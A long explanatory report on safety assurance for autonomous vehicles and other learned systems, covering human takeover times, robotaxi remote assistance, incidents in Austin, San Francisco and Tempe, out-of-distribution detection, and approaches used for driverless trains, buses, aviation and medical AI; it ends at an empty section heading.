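The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the camera and radar fail independently. If one camera failure in a thousand has a cause that also defeats the radar, double failures happen about once in 32 million hours, which is about 30 times more often than the target allows. Even if every double failure killed someone, the death rate would still be about 30 times lower than with human drivers. If one camera failure in ten has a shared cause and every double failure is fatal, the death rate is about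 three times higher than with human drivers. A developer with only three camera failures to examine could not tell these two cases apart. The data would also have to represent the streets where the cars will drive, including any new kinds of vehicle that appear there later.

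## Can a human take over when the system meets something new?

Proofs and automatic overrides both rely on perception software to describe the scene correctly, and that software is least reliable in scenes unlike its training data. Many designs leave those scenes to a person, either behind the wheel or working remotely.

### A driver who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle the hardest situations with little practice, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep people's skills fresh. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened.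 A more reliable system makes this worse, since its supervisor has less to do and less reason to expect trouble.

Researchers usually measure the effect in driving simulators. The car drives itself until an alarm sounds, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people at 70 mph with no urgent hazard ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds (about 140 metres at that speed) for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds (about 190 metres) for drivers who had been reading. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds (about 800 metres).

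Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found a shorter average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used emergencies, and people respond faster when a crash is close and more slowly when they are holding a phone or tablet. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking the wheel.

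UN rules for Level 3 motorway systems give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. That would be enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but not for the slowest. The driver also gets this warning only if the car detects that it needs help. Someone supervising a Level 2 car or a test vehicle may get no alarm at all.

A self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed, the software discarded the record of her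 earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier. It then depended on one person staying attentive throughout long, uneventful drives, and Bainbridge had given good reason not to expect that.

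### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi has no supervisor on board. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman distinguishes a supervisor, who must intervene even if the vehicle doesn't ask for help, from a "decider", who responds to individual requests. Remote assistants are mostly deciders. They don't have to stay alert while watching a road where nothing happens, but this also means that nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake without asking for help.

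A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software detects a situation that it cannot interpret or plan for with enough confidence.
2. The car slows down or stops, if it needs to.
3. It sends a question, together with live images and sometimes a proposed plan.
4. A dispatch system assigns the question to a free assistant with the right training.
5. The assistant answers it, approves the plan or suggests another path.
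6. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows or rejects it.

The car keeps driving itself throughout. According to Waymo (2024), its software continues to use new information while it waits, and the vast majority of these situations resolve without help. For example, a parked van blocking the lane may drive off.

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, replied that its assistants can advise a lorry but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Most of the other companies described the same limits. European rules also forbid the remote operator of a fully automated vehicle to drive it (DGITM, 2024).

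The companies conclude that their cars are safe without assistants. Koopman disagrees, and treats a robotaxi service as a hybrid of computer and human driver. A car can be safe without an assistant's answer only if it can wait safely for one, so the companies' claim holds on a quiet street but is doubtful on a freeway. Koopman sets four conditions for the hybrid to work: the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and authority to resolve the situation, and the answer must be right.

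### Knowing when to ask

A car's own confidence is an obvious trigger, but it is misleading for new things. A typical classifier gives each class a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a detector from before electric scooters knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and a scooter rider gets scores of 6, 3 and 0. The formula makes the rider a pedestrian with 95 per cent probability. No share is left over for "none of these", and a car that asks for help below 90 per cent would not ask.

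Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike those the system was trained on. Some methods compare the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on training examples. Others train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) tested several methods on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs, then tested it on photographs of unfamiliar plants, places and textures. A detector based on the network's own confidence wrongly accepted 67 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs. Their improved method, which caps unusually large values inside the network, still accepted 31 per cent.

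Detection is harder when the new thing resembles the old ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared how often detectors ranked an unfamiliar photograph as stranger than a familiar one. The confidence method did so about 85 per cent of the time when the unfamiliar photographs were clearly different and 76 per cent when they were similar. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A road worker with a hand-held stop sign is a similar case, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar.

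False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar scenes raises a false alarm on the other 5 per cent. If it made one independent judgement a second, each car would raise 180 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one every two hours, its false-alarm rate would have to be 360 times lower, at 1 in 7,200, and it would then miss more of the new scenes. Real cars can do better by combining evidence over several seconds, and newer detectors may be more accurate than those of 2021 and 2023. But operators publish no figures for how often their cars fail to ask for help, and in July 2026 Koopman still called the problem "far from a solved problem".

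The number of requests for remote help would not reveal those failures, because a car asks less often when it becomes wrongly confident as well as when it improves. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 per cent now, which it credits to better lane changes and avoidance. These figures are shares, so they don't show how much the total fell.

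### Grasping the scene

A human assistant joins a scene partway through. Koopman notes that the live picture may not show, for example, whether a person on the ground was hit or only tripped, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under the tyres. The assistant may need to replay the preceding seconds, which takes time.

A Waymo assistant typically spends seconds on one car, then returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city. In its letter to Markey, Waymo presents this as a way to reduce fatigue, and it probably is. But the assistant starts each request with no memory of the drive. Waymo also measures assistants by handling time as well as correctness, which could discourage them from looking at a confusing scene for another ten seconds.

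How a question is asked also affects what an assistant notices. An assistant who is asked "Is this lane closed?" will focus on the lane, and may answer correctly but overlook a police officer at the edge of the picture. Operators could test for this by adding hidden hazards to the simulated requests they already use for training, and could publish how often assistants notice them.

### Time and authority

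Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most crashes. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to understand a scene. Waymo says that its cars' requests for assistance aren't designed for avoiding collisions. Assistants usually step in after a crash, as one did in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Land Line reports that a pupil ran out between stopped cars into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

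The companies' disclosures about their operations vary a good deal. The table combines their replies with later answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Where assistants work | Delay in milliseconds | Can a person drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | not given | no |
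| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | no |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | no |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | no |
| Tesla | Texas and California | not given | yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | no |
| Zoox | United States | at worst 333 | no |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants, partly because of the longer signal delay. An extra tenth of a second matters for remote driving, where a person steers from live video. It matters much less for advice to a stopped car, since the assistant takes seconds to read the scene. The assistants' local knowledge is a better reason for concern. Waymo requires those in the Philippines, about half of its assistants, to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in local American rules, but they don't need a US licence.

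Of the seven companies, only Waymo said how many assistants it has on duty, about 70 worldwide for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. None disclosed how often its vehicles send requests for help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the assistants are.

When remote staff can only advise a car, it can reject good advice or fail to find a path it considers safe. Tesla lets an operator take direct control as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training. If the car can't be moved remotely, someone has to drive out to it.

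### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented case in which an answer failed happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, and was one of a series of school-bus violations there. This account comes from preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out while pupils boarded.

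An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

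The car met the first condition, since it stopped and sent the assistant a question. There was also time, because the car was stationary and could have waited for the bus to leave. The assistant either misunderstood the scene or understood it and gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined why. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US licence or received outdated images. The first seems unlikely because the Waymo assistants without US licences work in the Philippines. The second also seems unlikely because images delayed by a fraction of a second should still have shown the lights and stop arms.

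The office's other criticism is stronger. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car did not. Such a check can work for a suggested path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way, but it works poorly for a question of fact. In Koopman's example, a car requests help because it cannot determine whether a traffic light is red, so it has no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

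The car could still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a 90 per cent chance that the bus's signals are active, and that assistants are right 99 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the car's. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

or about one in twelve, which is far too high when children may be crossing. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce it to about one in a thousand if the two made errors independently. If a poor camera view caused the first error, the second assistant might well repeat it. Requiring two answers before a car passes a possible school bus would cost little, but requiring two for every request would double the workload.

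When an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo suspends their certification until they retrain. It also logs remote interactions for review. Motional trains its software on plans that its assistants have reviewed, so remote help can reduce the need for later help. An assistant's mistake could also enter the next version of the software this way, unless someone catches it first.

### When many cars ask at once

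A service needs few assistants in normal conditions. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once every two hours and each request takes one minute. That makes 1,500 requests an hour, or 25 a minute, which keeps 25 assistants busy on average. Requests bunch together by chance, so a company might schedule 35 or 40.

Now suppose that something unusual happens across a city and the cars send 1,000 extra requests within ten minutes, spread evenly. Those requests alone need 100 assistants. With fewer, a queue builds up:

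| Assistants free for the surge | Minutes per request | Queue after ten minutes | Wait for the last car in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | none | none |
| 70 | 1 | 300 cars | 4 minutes |
| 45 | 1 | 550 cars | 12 minutes |
| 45 | 2 | 775 cars | 34 minutes |

The third row is based on the assumption that 25 of 70 assistants are still busy with ordinary requests. The fourth adds the reasonable assumption that people take longer over confusing scenes. Even a modest staff shortage can therefore leave cars standing for half an hour, causing traffic jams that may lead to more requests.

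Waymo faced a surge in requests for human help in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

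According to a timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

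Both sides' figures need careful reading. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, at nearly two per car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that figure doesn't show how long they blocked other junctions.

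SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

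Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence largely supports him. The cars handled thousands of dark traffic signals, and the company had five hours between the first signs of the outage and the surge. But the software also contributed, because it was designed to wait at a junction for an answer that might not come.

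Waymo has since added an alarm that alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that every car there has that information and sends fewer requests. One human decision then replaces hundreds of identical ones, which is better than hiring enough assistants for the worst day of the year. Marking a region also leaves more decisions to the cars at junctions where police officers may be directing traffic by hand, as some did during the outage.

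An earthquake would be harder to handle than a blackout. It could damage roads and interrupt communications as well as knock out traffic signals, and no operator can rehearse one with a real fleet. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a blackout response went wrong, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say when it would increase its operational capacity to guarantee faster responses.

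### Stopping is not always safe

If no answer comes, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. AVSC (2023), a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes this as the designed response when circumstances exceed what the system can handle. Aurora's lorries, for example, would pull off the freeway. Motional's cars stay where they have stopped until someone helps, in person if necessary.

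The risk is "minimal" only relative to the alternatives. A car that stops on an empty side street adds almost no risk. On a freeway, the driver behind may not react in time. On a railway crossing, driving on is nearly always safer than stopping. In San Francisco, stopped cars that were safe for anyone inside them still held up an ambulance. The car has to understand its surroundings to choose the right place to stop, but it may be stopping because it doesn't understand them.

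In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misdiagnosed the crash and did not account for a person under the car. Koopman reports in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car had sent a crash alert to its remote centre but started moving without waiting for a response. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

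A rule that cars must wait for a person after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave some cars stopped in fast traffic. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an assistant's confirmation. In Santa Monica, however, the car stayed in its lane until an assistant directed it to the kerb. Waymo doesn't explain in its letter what determines whether a car pulls over on its own or waits for an assistant, or how the car would confirm that nobody was underneath.

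## Is the problem easier for trains, buses, aircraft and medical systems?

Much of the danger when a driverless vehicle stops comes from sharing a street with other traffic. When a driverless metro train stops in a tunnel, the signalling system holds back the trains behind it, and there is no ambulance for it to block. The train's designers also did not have to prepare it for a road worker with a hand-held stop sign, because they gave it a separate track where it will never meet one.

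Robotaxi companies also restrict where their cars operate. Waymo, for example, kept its cars off freeways and away from roads likely to flood. But a metro operator also controls most of what can get in front of its trains, which a robotaxi company can't do for its cars.

### How a barrier shortens the tail

Testing and repair deal with surprises one kind at a time, and only after each kind has turned up. A barrier makes many kinds of surprise less common at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. For example, a fence built in 1990 keeps out electric scooters as well as bicycles.

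The formula for surprises shows how much this is worth. Take again the fleet that faces 100,000 equally likely kinds and starts at one surprise per 10,000 miles. If a barrier prevents 99 per cent of the encounters, the fleet has one surprise per million miles from its first day. To get there by driving and repairing, it would need

exp(−T/10⁹) = 0.01

which gives T ≈ 4.6 billion miles, even if every repair worked.

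A metro line combines several barriers:

- Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out road vehicles and most pedestrians, and there are no level crossings.
- Platform doors, which open only when a train is standing at them, keep waiting passengers off the track.
- Dedicated tracks keep out freight trains and other services with different brakes and speeds.
- Central signalling follows the position of every train and gives each one permission to run as far as a stated point. If a train overruns that point or loses contact, it brakes automatically.

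Signalling also makes proofs more useful. The RSS guarantee depends on everybody following the rules, and one operator controls every train on a metro line.

*The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides in South Korea* (Chung et al., 2016) estimated that the doors reduced suicides at stations in Seoul by 89 per cent. The margin of error was wide, from 57 to 97 per cent, but even a 57 per cent reduction would be large, and the doors don't need to recognise anyone to work.

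Barriers can also create hazards. In January 2022 a passenger died at Qi'an Road station, on a driverless line in Shanghai, after becoming trapped between the train and the platform doors. Engineers at least know where this hazard is and can put a sensor in the gap, whereas on a street they would have to look for hazards everywhere.

### Driverless metros and their record

Railways describe automation by grade. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an article from a German research institute, gives the usual five:

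- GoA0: a driver runs the train by sight, without automation.
- GoA1: a driver runs the train, and automation helps in some situations, for instance by controlling the brakes.
- GoA2: the train runs automatically between stops. The driver starts it and operates the doors.
- GoA3: there is no driver, but an attendant on board operates the doors and can take over.
- GoA4: there are no operating staff on board, though a control centre can intervene.

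*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) equates GoA4 with SAE Level 5. Level 4 fits a metro better, because metro trains can run only on the line built for them.

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 metro line, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Roughly 115 of the world's 831 metro lines, or 14 per cent, were GoA4, with a total length of 2,279 km. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km in December 2018 and expected the total to triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule, but it slightly more than doubled.

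UITP counts lines, cars and journeys in its 2025 brief, but not accidents, so it gives no worldwide accident rate. Driverless lines have about 9 per cent of all metro cars. If they carry a similar share of passengers, they account for about 5 billion journeys a year. Serious accidents on them have been rare enough to make international news.

Two of those accidents show what can still go wrong, though neither happened because software misread an unfamiliar scene. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused a driverless train to set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train under manual control on a line built for automatic trains ran into an automatic train, injuring more than 200 people.

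Most driverless metros don't need learned perception. A train's computer needs data on the train's position and speed, how far it may go and whether its doors have closed, and conventional sensors and signalling supply all of this. Simple devices can be enough even on a line without platform doors. On Vancouver's SkyTrain, sensors beside the platforms stop trains when something enters the track area. These sensors don't have to distinguish a child from a suitcase, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay.

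### Tracks that other people can reach

Main lines are much harder to close off. They have level crossings, ordinary platforms and long stretches with poor fencing or none, so someone has to watch for cars, people, animals and fallen trees. safe.trAIn (2025), a presentation from a German project on driverless regional trains, assumes that only machine learning can take over this task.

Trains take a long distance to stop because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so their sensors must detect obstacles from far away. A regional train braking at 1 m/s² from 160 km/h would need about 990 metres to stop. At that distance, a 1.7-metre person would be only about seven pixels tall in a camera image 4,000 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view.

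The software must also work out which track the person is on. At 990 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the person's estimated position sideways by 1.7 metres, more than the distance between the rails. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a paper on freight trains, identifies the detection distance and the need to link obstacles to tracks as the two differences from the same task in cars.

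In other ways, the problem is easier for trains. A train can't steer, so the main decision is whether to brake. Any large object on the track calls for much the same response, so confusing a scooter rider with a pedestrian matters less than it would for a car. Human train drivers also can't always stop in time, because at night or on a curve they may not see an obstacle until it is a few hundred metres away. If regulators require a machine to match a human driver, that is a much lower standard than never hitting anything.

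*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* separates obstacle detection from the train's reaction. Engineers can use conventional methods to specify and certify how the train reacts to a reported obstacle, so the main new problem is the learned detector. The proposed detector uses redundant channels intended to fail independently. As with a car's cameras and radar, the benefit depends on how independent the failures are.

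### What safe.trAIn could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe how safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument for learned obstacle detection. The project listed 22 concerns specific to machine learning, such as wrong labels, poor robustness and inadequate description of operating conditions. It broke each relevant concern into checkable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible, and then looked for evidence. Experts had to set many of the thresholds because it was often unclear how a given score affected the safety of the whole train.

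The project found suitable methods for many of the concerns, but it could not demonstrate that it had dealt with two that matter most here:

- Corner cases. Developers would need a way to find the corner cases within the operating conditions and show that the detector handles them. In service, the train would also need to recognise reliably when a scene was unlike its training data.
- Synthetic data. The project had a theoretical argument for handling the gap between simulated and real images, but it could not show that the gap was harmless.

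The project did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs, and it did not apply existing methods for detecting when conditions have drifted from the training data. It also dismissed the concern that the meaning of "obstacle" might change, arguing that humans will not evolve during the life of a train. This is reasonable for the human body but less convincing for what people carry, wear or ride, though a train can respond to most of these things in the same way.

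Fraunhofer IKS presents the results more favourably. It developed PROWL, a method for detecting objects outside the stated operating conditions without labelled examples, and it led work on a German standard for describing those conditions on railways. These are useful tools, but developing a detector does not show that it is reliable enough. The technical inspection bodies involved, the TÜVs, made only a conceptual assessment, and no regulator approved a train. DIN, the German standards institute, reports that the project developed its GoA4 system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field.

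The project got little help from existing rules. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the main railway safety standard does not cover machine learning development, and that the 2023 software standard discusses machine learning only in general terms in an annex. An earlier project paper, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), called the safety assurance of driverless trains on unrestricted track unsolved in general. The later findings give no reason to change that judgement.

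### Using what the railway already knows

A railway is still more orderly than a street, even where people can reach the track, and engineers can use that order to check a learned component. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulated trains that read trackside signals with a neural network. In one design, the positions of the signals are known in advance, and a formally specified controller stops the train if the network fails to detect a signal where there should be one. A car can't check for pedestrians this way, because their positions aren't known in advance.

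The experiments also show how safety can conflict with usefulness. Without additional checks, every run was safe, but only because the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there. The train halted at the first one and never got far enough to read a real signal correctly. In four of the six settings tested, between 63 and 83 per cent of runs were safe. These figures come from an early experiment with a weak detector, so they don't show how railway software usually performs.

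A more practical approach is to start with an easier journey. AutomatedTrain, a project of Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and other partners, is automating train trips between a depot and the first or last station. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, says the trains carry no passengers on these trips and run at no more than 40 km/h. At the same braking rate as before, a train at that speed stops in about 62 metres instead of 990, and a person at that distance takes up about 105 pixels instead of seven.

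The trains also run under full supervision by the European Train Control System, which limits how far each one may go, so the project's obstacle detection doesn't need to cover collisions with other trains. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* explains that the system compares its sensor readings with a digital map and a precise position. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a train has prepared itself, run its own checks and travelled driverless on an open network. This demonstrates that the technology can work, but it doesn't show how often the train would miss an obstacle, and it gives little evidence about a full train at 160 km/h.

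Trams run more slowly than regional trains, but often in streets full of people. A tram that brakes at 2.5 m/s² in an emergency needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it can't swerve. Its software doesn't have to choose a path, but it does have to predict whether a person at the kerb is about to step out, a task much closer to a robotaxi's than to a metro's.

### Buses

Buses also share the street, but their routes are fixed. Engineers can map every stop and junction, record the route hundreds of times and choose roads without difficult turns. This limits the roads and junctions the system must handle, but not the people and vehicles it could meet there.

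In Scotland, Stagecoach ran CAVForth, a self-driving bus service, on a 14-mile route between Fife and Edinburgh from May 2023 to February 2025. The buses travelled at up to 50 mph, each with a safety driver at the wheel and a second member of staff for the passengers. The partners ended the service because too few people used it. In Jacksonville, Florida, the local transport authority opened a 3.5-mile downtown route in June 2025 using self-driving vans, each with an attendant on board.

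Neither service shows that a bus can safely run without staff. A safety driver can correct a mistake before it becomes a crash, so a record without crashes may reflect the driver's skill as much as the software's. To tell how much each contributed, an operator would have to publish every intervention and work out what the bus would have done without it. The Scottish service also had more staff on board than an ordinary bus, so it saved no money on labour that could make up for low demand.

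Braking is a bigger problem for buses than for cars, because bus passengers may be standing and seldom wear seat belts. If a bus can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s² to keep people on their feet, it needs about 64 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 16 metres for a car that brakes at 6 m/s². In an emergency, the bus can brake harder to avoid injuring someone outside, but this risks injuring its passengers.

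False alarms do more harm on buses, where passengers don't usually wear belts. In February 2020 a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly from about 7 mph, and a seated passenger fell to the floor. NHTSA suspended passenger service on shuttles of that make across the United States. A runtime monitor that is acceptable in a robotaxi, where passengers wear belts, might brake too readily for a bus.

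Passengers also create situations that have nothing to do with driving. A driverless bus has to detect a coat caught in the door, a wheelchair user waiting for the ramp, or a child running back for a bag. It also has no staff on board to help an ill passenger, stop a fight or lead people out of a smoke-filled vehicle. A remote assistant can speak to the passengers and call the emergency services, but can't physically help them.

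### Aircraft: cover a declared domain

Commercial aircraft operate in a much more controlled environment than buses do. Air traffic controllers keep them apart, trained crews fly them, and runways have standard markings. But an aircraft in flight has nowhere to stop, so a learned component can't respond to every surprise by shutting down.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its approach in a concept paper of March 2024. Conventional software certification checks a program against its requirements step by step. This works poorly for a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for each parameter. EASA therefore adds "learning assurance", a set of planned checks meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises well enough. In outline, it works like this:

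1. The applicant describes what the system is for, how people will use it and the conditions in which it will operate. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain.
2. The applicant defines a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component alone. The permitted range of one quantity may depend on another.
3. The applicant collects data for that domain and checks that they are correct, complete and representative.
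4. Engineers train the model and test whether it performs well on data it has not seen and under all foreseeable conditions.
5. They freeze the model before approval, so it can't go on learning in service, and monitor how it performs.

A hypothetical system that finds the runway in a camera image might have a domain of approach angles from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, distances of up to five kilometres, and a minimum visibility that rises with distance. If its data set had no images taken at dusk from more than three kilometres, the applicant could see the gap and either add those images or exclude those conditions from the domain.

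This is type coverage within a stated boundary, which lets an inspector check the claim. Like combinatorial testing, it can miss conditions that nobody listed. If closed runways weren't listed, the data could fill every range without including any of the large crosses that mark them.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component. Developers still have to work out how to define the two domains and trace each requirement to the network.

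EASA's limits on machine learning are stricter than its method alone would require. Each piece of aviation software has an assurance level, with A for the most critical functions. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, because some of the methods needed to show that they meet the objectives do not exist yet. In effect, this keeps machine learning out of functions whose failure could by itself cause a catastrophe.

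EASA's AI rules were still unfinished in September 2026. Its first proposed specifications date from 10 November 2025, according to its paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March, that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft that extends its guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

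EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, is preparing an industry standard on a similar timetable. The standard, ED-324, is for the development and certification of aircraft and ground equipment that uses AI. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development, and the EUROCAE working group gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Medicine: the option not to answer

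Hospitals can't control which patients arrive the way a metro controls access to its track. Liu and Feng give rare diseases as another example of the curse of rarity, because a program must find nearly all the cases without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and a program detects 99 per cent of cases and correctly clears 99 per cent of healthy patients. Among a million patients, it finds 99 of the 100 cases but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Rarity also makes training difficult, since a hospital that scans 50,000 patients a year would record only about five cases.

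A medical AI system can perform worse at a new hospital even when the disease is common. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They then tested it on new images from both institutions and on images from Indiana University. When comparing a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia to one without, the network rated the first as more likely to show pneumonia 93.1 per cent of the time for the two familiar institutions and 81.5 per cent of the time for Indiana.

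Part of the first score probably came from recognising the hospital rather than the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 per cent of the others, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 86.1 per cent. The researchers also found that a network could identify the source of an image almost perfectly. The Indiana result has a wide margin of error, since only about 1 per cent of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia, but the drop in score is clear. More images from the same two places would have done little to stop the network using the hospital as a clue.

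Unlike a moving car, a diagnostic program can decline to answer. Suppose a program reads 10,000 X-rays and gets 500 (5 per cent) wrong. If it answers only the 7,000 cases it is most confident about, and gets 1 per cent of those wrong, it makes 70 mistakes and leaves 3,000 images to a radiologist, whose reading work still falls by 70 per cent.

Referring three cases in ten would be unworkable for a robotaxi. In the earlier example, a car that judged the scene once a second could call for help needlessly in only one of every 7,200 judgements. The image program can refer a share of its cases more than 2,000 times as large, because an X-ray does not change before a radiologist sees it, and the radiologist can look at it for as long as necessary.

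The option works only if the program reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A network that has learned to recognise a hospital may make wrong predictions about its patients with high confidence, just as a detector may confidently label a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Some medical systems also can't wait for a doctor, which makes them more like a vehicle than an X-ray reader. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, fails if it doesn't sound until a doctor has time to look, and an automatic insulin pump must either deliver a dose or withhold it.

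### Four properties compared

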